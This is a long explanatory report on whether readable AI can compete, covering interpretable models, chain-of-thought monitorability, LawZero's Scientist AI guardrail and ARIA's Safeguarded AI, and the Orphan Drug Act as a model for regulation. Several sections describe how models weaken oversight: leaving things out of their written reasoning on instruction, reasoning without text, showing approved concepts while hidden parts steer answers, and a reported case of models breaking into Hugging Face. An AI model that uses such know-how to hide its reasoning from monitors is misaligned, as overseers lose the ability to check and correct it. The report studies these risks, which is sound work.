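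In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network's internals readable too. They forced most of a model's weights to zero, which left each unit with only a few connections. They could then trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as tracking whether quoted text in a program began with a single or double quotation mark. They estimated that these models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

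The designs differ so much in efficiency partly because they make different parts of the model readable. In Steerling-8B and Backpack, readers can see how the model combines its concepts or senses at the end, but an opaque network determines which ones matter. OpenAI's sparse models expose much more of the calculation but are far less efficient. Guide Labs' results therefore give little reason to expect that a model readable throughout would be efficient.

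### From loss to market share

If an interpretable model's loss stayed a constant percentage higher than that of opaque models, it would stay a roughly constant time behind them. If developers' compute budgets quadruple every year, a model that needs 18% more compute is about six weeks behind, and one that needs 2.3 times as much is about seven months behind. The best open-weight models are two or three months behind closed ones and still attract many users, though their low prices help.

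But the absolute cost would keep growing. An 18% surcharge adds $180,000 to a $1 million training run and $180 million to a $1 billion one. A company with a small niche would have to pay that on top of the ordinary cost of keeping up.

For now, most of the gap between Steerling-8B and frontier models comes from its small training budget and would remain even if its concept module cost nothing. Its main training run used 320 processors for about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $320,000 at $2 an hour.

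#### Training after pretraining

The scaling study measures loss during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Frontier developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as solving a problem or repairing a program. Guide Labs' June study covers training only through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, so it doesn't show whether interpretable models gain as much from reinforcement learning as opaque ones do.

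Reinforcement learning could also make the explanations worse. If developers reward only correct answers, the model may store useful information in the residual, or in concepts whose names don't describe it. Developers could keep penalising this during reinforcement learning, but they would need accurate concept labels for the model's own output, including solutions unlike anything in the original data. Guide Labs has suggested rewarding models for using particular concepts, but a model trained that way might learn to display the approved concepts while other parts of the model influence its answer.

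Small differences in reliability also matter more on long tasks. Suppose an opaque model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and an interpretable one 98.5% of the time. The opaque model would complete a 10-step task correctly 90% of the time, and the interpretable one 86%. For a 100-step task, the figures are 37% and 22%. As customers give AI longer tasks, the interpretable model can fall further behind even if the difference per step stays the same, unless people or programs catch mistakes along the way.

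### Customers

Guide Labs says it raised $9.3 million in seed funding led by Initialized Capital. It launched Clarity in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Plant and Guo asked companies to get in touch about developing interpretable models for their own fields, but did not name a customer. The blog posts Guide Labs had listed by October 29 covered research and engineering, and none had a title announcing a customer or revenue.

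Buyers can already get some of what Clarity offers by writing a better prompt. Guide Labs tested whether users could steer the model towards a concept by activating that concept directly, and scored the results from 0 to 2 for relevance and writing quality combined. Direct steering scored 1.148 after extra training for this purpose, while describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on an earlier version of the model. Plant and Guo acknowledge that prompts often work for adding a concept but consider them less reliable for keeping one out, so suppression may be easier to sell.

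Clarity can also show which passages in the training data most resemble an answer. That could help someone find a source to check, but the resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the answer.

Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reports that Goodfire, which studies the inside of existing models, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and already had business customers. The round was about 16 times the size of Guide Labs' seed round. Seed rounds are usually much smaller than later ones, so the difference partly reflects the companies' ages. But Goodfire's tools complement opaque models, so its customers can keep the models they already use, while Guide Labs has to persuade customers to switch to a weaker one.

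## Readable reasoning in frontier models

Frontier developers got a different kind of readability without giving customers a weaker model. Their reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before answering, because this improves the answers. This text, called the chain of thought, gives developers a partial view of a model's reasons, but that view got worse in 2026.

### Why models write out their working

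Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which choose each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information moves only upwards through the stack. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but the model can send a result back to the bottom only by writing it down as a token.

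If each layer can perform one step of reasoning, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the limit rises to about 100,000 steps. This model therefore can't solve a problem with 500 steps, each depending on the one before, unless it writes out its reasoning.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. Reinforcement learning mostly does not grade the reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to correct answers becomes more common. It is usually readable because the model first learned from human writing. Developers paid to generate this text because it improved the answers, and would have done so even if nobody had read it.

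OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a reader could learn from a model's written reasoning, using 13 tests in 24 settings. In some tests, researchers added a hint to a question and checked whether a second AI model could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. In others, they used problems with only a few valid solutions and asked the second model which one the first had used.

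Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced a score for how well a reader can detect a behavior, such as a model's use of a hint. It multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the reader catches by the share of cases without it that the reader correctly rules out. A reader that spots 90% of the hints a model used, and wrongly reports a hint in 20% of the other cases, scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Guessing by coin flip scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 0. In almost every setting, readers that saw the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor.

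### Why the text need not match the computation

A model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A 100-layer model can solve a 20-step problem without writing anything, so any text it does produce may have little to do with how it got the answer, and can be as unreliable as a post-hoc explanation. On a 500-step problem, at least some of the real reasoning has to pass through the text, though other parts can still be missing.

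In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. OpenAI's tests also found very low readability when researchers tried to tell whether a model was shaping its answer to please the user.

Korbak and colleagues add that nothing forces a model to use words with their ordinary meanings. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning gets good results, and in earlier experiments it sometimes made models drift away from readable English.

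### Commercial pressure on the text

Written reasoning costs money because a model has to compute every token. If a task takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million, the reasoning costs 20 cents. A model that needs only 5,000 tokens saves 15 cents per task, or $150,000 over a million tasks.

Readable reasoning also takes time to produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) advertises that Astra, released that September, scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Shorter reasoning probably explains only part of the speedup, but customers who want faster answers are in effect asking for less written reasoning.

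Developers also have reasons to keep the reasoning text from customers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the original text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival can train a cheaper model on copied reasoning, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) also treats protecting the exact text as a matter of safety and national security.

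A customer of such a model therefore cannot check its reasoning, even when the developer can, so the model is still opaque if the standard is that outsiders can check it. But Korbak and colleagues warn that publishing the text would put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless, which could make it less informative.

#### Reasoning without text

Researchers have also tried to make models reason without writing out their steps. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues fed a model's hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that could run the same layers repeatedly before choosing a word, a method called recurrent depth. The model did better on reasoning tests when it repeated those layers more times.

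Reasoning in hidden states is attractive partly because words carry little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most about 18 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Steerling-8B, can hold 65,536 bits if each number takes 16. A model may not be able to use all of that capacity, but it loses nearly all of it when it writes a single token.

In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says that OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the example above, doubling the depth would raise the limit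 from 100 unwritten steps to 200. Astra would still need to write out its working on long problems, but a developer that found extra passes profitable could keep adding them.

### What developers agreed to do

In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues called for preserving readable reasoning. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing as individuals. They asked developers to build tests of how much the written reasoning reveals, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability fell during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model.

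The paper suggested that developers document any decision to adopt an unreadable design, but it did not call for ruling such designs out. It said that losing a little readability might be worthwhile if the same change made a model much safer.

OpenAI has done much of what the paper asked on measurement. It released most of its test data in April 2026, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has nearly 30 pages on the subject and includes an outside evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Under the EU's code of practice, companies file the requested reports with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

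Commitments about training have been harder to keep. OpenAI aims not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well. The company later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out subtler effects. Anthropic has reported a similar accident.

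### The measured decline

AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, rating each problem by the time a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had passed about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra's system card gave an earlier estimate of about 30 minutes, which AISI cautioned might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the test because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

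AISI also told models to leave specific things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models leave things out without being told to.

In OpenAI's own version of this test, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The more easily a model can change its written reasoning without changing its answer, the less that reasoning reveals about how it reached the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI called the low scores of the models it tested good news and found that models' control over their written reasoning fell with more training after pretraining. Astra's control, however, rose during reinforcement learning.

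These tests measure conditions that make reasoning readable, but do not directly measure how much a reader can learn from it. Astra also did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's direct tests, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged a decline in its Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties people rely on to oversee AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. AISI had forecast this weakening only that May, in Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews.

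#### Causes

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without text when pretraining gives them a lower perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss is the main aim of pretraining, so developers can hardly avoid this effect as they improve their models.

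Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow.

*Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt that capability explains everything. The paper predicts that a model of Astra's general ability would manage 5-to-9-minute problems without written working, well short of the 30 minutes estimated for Astra. Recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the text, or training data that describes how laboratories monitor their models could account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with several of these causes. The cause matters because developers can reverse a change of architecture or remove data, but are unlikely to give up capability.

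Some evidence suggests that a model's capability and the readability of its reasoning can change independently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers affects both, and found that reasoning did not always become more readable as it improved. If the two are partly independent, developers may be able to improve readability without making models weaker.

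### Decline without a competitor

In chess, a better evaluation replaced a readable one, but anyone who wanted the old version could keep it. In frontier models, readable reasoning is declining within the leading products, without rivals having to take their customers. It has no separate niche to protect it, because the readable and less readable models are successive versions of one product with the same buyers.

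The Price equation from Hendrycks's argument covers this case. If every customer moves from a model that scores 70 on a readability scale to a successor that scores 60, no product has spread faster than another, so the covariance term is zero. Average readability still falls by 10 points, and the whole drop comes from the last term, which measures the change between a system and its successor.

Most customers had little reason to object, since they never saw the full text. Developers and outside investigators were its main users. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate how OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, said the team had depended heavily on written reasoning. The public benefits from such investigations, but the price of a model doesn't reflect that benefit, so developers have too little incentive to keep reasoning readable.

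Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects that developers will soon be unable to release more capable models responsibly unless they can monitor them. Customers who want to read a model's full reasoning can use open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, and keep an old version for as long as they like. They would give up some capability, and newer open models may well follow the same trend.

### The price of keeping it

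Developers could still keep reasoning readable by using more compute. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to read. The company calls the extra compute a "monitorability tax". It has not published a single figure for this tax, but invented numbers can illustrate how it works.

| | Tokens written | Computing per token | Total computing |
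|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Large model, somewhat longer reasoning | 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 |

If the first two rows give equally good answers, readability requires 50% more computing. A developer willing to use 6,000 units could instead choose the third row and get slightly better answers, so the tax can also be lost capability. OpenAI describes that loss as small and the gain in readability as large.

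The estimate leaves out waiting time. If the small model writes each token twice as fast, its answer still takes three times as long, which would more than cancel the speed OpenAI advertises for Astra. OpenAI also trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming. A smaller model can make up for its size by reasoning longer when the large model reasons briefly. On the hardest problems, where the large model already reasons at length, the smaller one may not catch up however much it writes.

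A cheaper option is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI found that asking a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer, and reading the model's new reasoning revealed more than reading the original reasoning alone. If a follow-up costs as much as the first answer, asking one in 1% of cases raises a company's costs by 1%. The results were preliminary and came from models that were older than Astra and had to write out more of their reasoning than Astra does.

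People inside OpenAI disagree about how much readable reasoning is worth. Joshua Achiam argued that written reasoning was always too fragile to rely on in the long term and that effort should go into other ways of making models legible. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and nothing can replace it.

A developer that is alone in keeping its models' reasoning readable has to sell slower or weaker answers than its rivals. Several OpenAI employees have therefore called for a standard that covers all the leading laboratories. OpenAI itself promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not say what the limit was, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

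## Two publicly backed programmes, Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

Customers of frontier AI developers mostly do not pay for readable reasoning, but governments are funding two attempts to build AI that people can check. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is designing Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without having goals. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which began as a plan to allow only AI actions that came with proofs of safety. LawZero intends to start with a guardrail for opaque models, and ARIA is building tools for such models to use, so neither programme now depends on displacing them.

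### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025. The core of LawZero's Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor. A user enters a statement, and the Predictor returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

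Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and LawZero argues that this leads them to pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would learn from the same text in a different form. Before training, software would label direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems as facts, and record everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date.

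*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record covers only the fact that the page made this claim. The statement that the Earth does accelerate this way is separate and unobserved, so the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data.

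Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone mentions it. A website would publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Once the website publishes it, the probability is

0.1 × 0.9/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

A second, independent and equally reliable website would raise this to about 69%, while a site that copied the first would leave it unchanged. A model trained to imitate the websites would just learn to repeat the claim.

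A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for each record, and these must include the claim itself. When a user asks a question, it can also list intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and uses these estimates in its answer, so the statements are more than an explanation added afterwards. But the network can also answer directly, and it may hold information that is never expressed in words, so part of the system remains opaque.

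### Consequence invariance

A forecaster who can influence events can be accurate by making the forecasts come true. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive. Nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what its outputs cause, so it learns from a fixed set of records. Developers may add later observations of its forecasts' effects only to the data for a new training run, and they may not choose between versions based on how events turned out after release.

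The formal definition uses symmetry. Take two futures that follow the same past and are equally likely under the system's starting assumptions, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails. If σ swaps their labels and Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps of training, then

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν is the probability that training turns one version into the next. A training process that favoured Predictors whose forecasts led to heads would break this rule.

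The rule has no effect when the past already determines what will happen, because there is then nothing to swap. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the rule is difficult to test from the system's behaviour alone. An outsider would probably have to inspect the training process.

### The safety argument

Even without such an incentive, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper, first published in late June 2026, tries to put an upper limit on that chance. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it with a guardrail in place would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold.

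Imagine grouping all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because the overall chance is an average across the bands and the chance in each band is at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and for that the paper offers informal arguments and further assumptions.

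Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the share of dangerous Predictors comes out so small because the calculation treats the errors as independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors held it, the share would be 1%. They accept in the appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affected the loss.

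The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the argument by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The argument covers only hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built on top of it. It also relies on software that sorts the training text correctly. The paper specifies what that software must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

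### How the guardrail decides

Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program, known as the scaffold, gets two estimates from the Predictor: the probability of harm if it releases the answer, p₁, and the probability if it does not, p₀. It withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, and any sensible threshold would block the answer.

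With α at 0.1, each answer can raise the odds of harm by about 10%. If these effects accumulated, fifty answers could multiply the odds by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to check the total separately.

The same test can apply to another system's actions. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of safeguards, gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The scaffold compares the predicted risks with fixed limits before allowing the installation.

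### Turning a predictor into an agent

Like Karnofsky's tools, a predictor becomes an agent if a program repeatedly carries out whichever action the predictor scores highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent. They reply that its goals would be in code that people wrote and can audit, instead of in the network's weights, and that the Predictor could still block harmful steps. This helps a careful developer but would not stop a careless one from leaving out the guardrail.

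Predicting can also amount to acting without any such loop. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, because few customers withdraw their money, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because everyone does. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so choosing between them means choosing how likely the bank is to fail. The paper assigns that choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria such as preferring the less harmful outcome. People can then see how the system chooses, but its choice still influences the world.

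A related worry is that the network might develop its own planner during training. The reply is that a hidden planner would still need to make many coordinated errors to cause harm, so the argument again depends on whether C and R are small.

They also address the objection that more active systems would outcompete a predictor. The scaffold can search databases, run code and use other tools, so the whole system need not be passive. But consequence invariance rules out training the Predictor by reinforcement learning on the results of its actions, which is how frontier models learn many long tasks.

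According to the paper, a Predictor could in principle predict text as well as a language model given the same data and computing power. LawZero has gone further and said that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of forecasts, a system built on the Predictor might not complete a week of programming as well as a frontier model. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no estimate of the performance gap.

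### Who is paying for Scientist AI

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). In a joint declaration that month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

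On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. That figure is a maximum, although some news coverage called the money secured. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. In July, Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) planned to use to train core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

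This is a lot of money for a research group, but not for a frontier developer. LawZero had roughly 40 employees in July and hoped eventually to have well over 300. If each of 300 employees cost C$300,000 a year, the full commitment would last just over three years, with nothing left for computing. The same money would cover less than a third of a US$1 billion training run. Adapting an existing language model would save money, but LawZero would have to give up part of its safety case, which requires a Predictor trained only on sorted records.

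Public funding acts like the refuge in the ecological models, keeping the project going whether or not anyone buys its product. How long the funding lasts depends on what the governments want. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment strengthens the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Foreign companies cannot easily provide that, so LawZero has some protection from them. But a Canadian developer of ordinary opaque models could provide it just as well, and Solomon has praised one, Cohere, alongside LawZero.

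LawZero vice-president Catherine Saine says in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that the immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. She also hopes to work the method into those companies' own models. LawZero's leaders don't plan to begin by competing with ChatGPT, but Saine says LawZero might eventually offer a complete alternative.

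### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. It wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers". People would write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen. An AI would propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that the proposal met the specification. The gatekeeper would check the proof and reject any proposal that failed.

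As a simple example, let x be a grid's deviation from its target frequency, in hundredths of a hertz. Each second, a controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and changes in demand add or subtract up to 1:

x(next) = 0.9x + d, with d between −1 and 1.

The specification requires x to stay between −10 and 10. If x is in that range now, the next value is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 and at least −10, so x stays in the range at every future second. Finding such an argument for a real grid could be extremely hard, but a small program could check it.

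The guarantee applies to the real grid only if the model describes it accurately. If demand can actually change the deviation by 2 each second, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real grid could drift almost to 20.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI that could write these models and proofs. It stopped the selection of a team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the skills the team was supposed to develop would soon be available anyway, and that he would probably have selected nobody.

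Events have supported this judgement. Within a year, general-purpose models were writing millions of lines of checked proof. A specialised system would have competed with them for almost the same job with far less money. ARIA could have kept it going without customers, but public funding protects a technology only while the funder still sees a reason for it.

The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit for writing, storing and checking proofs. Dalrymple expected frontier developers to use it for training their models as well as for verification. A proof checker would be harder for a model to cheat during training than ordinary software tests. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful.

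*Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 by the programme's new director, Ammann, gives another reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in time, and without it, companies that used gatekeepers would bear the safety tax alone. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where the HACMS helicopter had already shown what verified software could do. One early idea was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that send their control signals over the internet.

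Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects other people to develop its most important applications after that, and lists the toolkit's long-term maintenance as an open question. Free software can outlast its funding if enough people need it and someone keeps fixing its bugs.

### Estimates and proofs

Both programmes now complement opaque models. ARIA dropped its own competing AI, while LawZero described Scientist AI as a possible guardrail from early on and has put off deciding whether to build a rival model.

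The two programmes use similar measures of safety. ARIA's specifications can limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and LawZero's guardrail estimates something close to that probability. ARIA wants a proof within a mathematical model, so the checker can be simple, but somebody has to define the harm mathematically. LawZero lets designers describe the harm in ordinary language, so its guardrail could cover manipulation or bad advice, but the Predictor has to correctly interpret what it evaluates.

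### How capable a guardrail has to be

A proof checker can be far weaker than the system it checks, but LawZero's guardrail probably cannot, because it has to predict what an action will do. If an agent submits a patch with a flaw too subtle for the Predictor to recognise, the Predictor can wrongly report a low risk without any deception. The safety argument does not cover mistakes of this kind.

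Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding approval when the Predictor is uncertain. That makes a weak guardrail safer, but it also blocks useful work. Suppose an opaque system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that the guardrail correctly classifies every action it can assess and flags the rest as uncertain.

| Actions the guardrail can assess | Harmful actions allowed, if it allows the rest | Useful actions blocked, if it blocks the rest |
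|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 99 |
| 50% | 5 | 495 |

As the opaque system improves and the guardrail does not, more of the proposals become too difficult for the guardrail to assess. The customer must then accept more harm or lose more useful work, so the safety tax grows. The table's figures also depend on harmful actions being no harder to assess than others. If the opaque system tends to cause harm that is hard to recognise, all ten harmful actions could be among the 1% that the guardrail cannot assess.

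A weaker guardrail can be adequate where dangerous actions are easy to recognise. It can detect a transfer to an unknown account without following the trading strategy. It can also reserve longer checks for a few critical decisions, which limits total computing time. For harms that people can define precisely, the opaque system could be required to supply a proof, which leaves the difficult work to the more capable system. *AI Safety* recommends adding partly independent checks so that one Predictor's blind spots matter less.

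LawZero's guardrail will also have to compete with other guardrails. A frontier developer can use one of its own models to monitor another, and that monitor may understand the proposed actions better than LawZero's would. LawZero's selling point is that its Predictor would be more honest, but customers may find that hard to judge until a monitor misses something serious. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that the staff would still open champagne if other models became so safe that LawZero's product was "only 10 per cent better" and nobody bought it.

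## Laws that reserve a market

Canada and Germany can pay for Scientist AI, but they can't make anyone use it. Some laws do influence what people buy. A regulatory carve-out is a part of a market where the law requires or favours products with a stated property, such as being small, fixed or readable.

In Chesson's terms, a subsidy for the weaker product brings the fitness ratio closer to 1, while a rule that bars the stronger product from some buyers reduces niche overlap. Such a rule protects the weaker product however large the performance gap is, but it costs those buyers more as the gap grows. Suppose a rule keeps 1,000 hospitals from using an opaque system that would save each of them $10,000 a year, so together they forgo $10 million a year. If the system improves enough to save each hospital $100,000 a year, they forgo $100 million, and they and the vendor have ten times as much reason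 to lobby for repeal.

### The Orphan Drug Act

Before 1983, American companies rarely developed drugs for rare diseases, because too few patients would buy them to cover the cost of clinical trials. A disease generally counts as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. Under the Orphan Drug Act, a company gets seven years during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve the same drug from anyone else for the same disease. The act also introduced a tax credit for half the cost of the trials. Companies can apply for research grants and skip the FDA's application fee, which is now more than $4 million.

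Suppose a drug's trials cost $200 million and the drug earns $40 million a year until someone copies it. If a copy appears after three years, the company loses $80 million. With seven years of exclusivity, the drug brings in $280 million, and the original tax credit cuts the trial costs to $100 million.

Companies brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the decade before the act. Lewis Fermaglich and Kathleen Miller of the FDA counted 882 orphan designations that led to an approval between 1983 and 2022, covering 392 diseases. Advances in biotechnology during those years account for some of the increase. The economist Wesley Yin found in 2008 that the act caused a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of the rare diseases. It had less effect on the rarest, where even a generous subsidy does little because there are hardly any buyers.

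Patients and insurers pay for the exclusivity through higher prices. Among the 100 best-selling drugs in the United States in 2018, orphan drugs cost an average of about $151,000 per patient per year, compared with $34,000 for other drugs, according to the research company EvaluatePharma. Some of that difference would exist without the act, because the maker of an orphan drug has to recover its costs from fewer patients. But Firdapse, a drug for a rare muscle-weakening disease, went on sale at $375,000 a year even though a small family company had been giving patients a nearly identical medicine for free.

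Companies can also divide a common disease into rare ones. A disease with 600,000 patients does not qualify, but four subtypes with 150,000 patients each might. The FDA tries to prevent this by accepting a subtype only if the drug would be unsuitable for the other patients. Yin found in 2009 that the act had nevertheless increased trials for rare subdivisions of common diseases, although some of those drugs were probably well suited to the smaller group. In 2017, Kaiser Health News reported that about a third of orphan approvals had gone to repurposed mass-market drugs, such as the arthritis drug Humira, or to drugs with several orphan approvals.

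Drug companies and patient groups have defended the act effectively. Congress voted in 1990 to limit exclusivity when a drug's market outgrew the threshold, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill. Congress halved the tax credit in 2017 to help pay for other tax cuts, but in 2025 it exempted more orphan drugs from Medicare's price negotiations, a change the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost about $8.8 billion over ten years.

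Exclusivity would do little for verifiable AI, because it blocks copies but not better products. In the 1980s, Genentech had exclusive rights to its growth hormone, but the FDA still approved Eli Lilly's because the molecule was slightly different. An opaque AI system differs from a readable one far more than those two molecules differed. The grants and the tax credit would be more useful to a verifiable vendor, whose main problem is paying for development with few customers.

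### Medical algorithms that stay fixed

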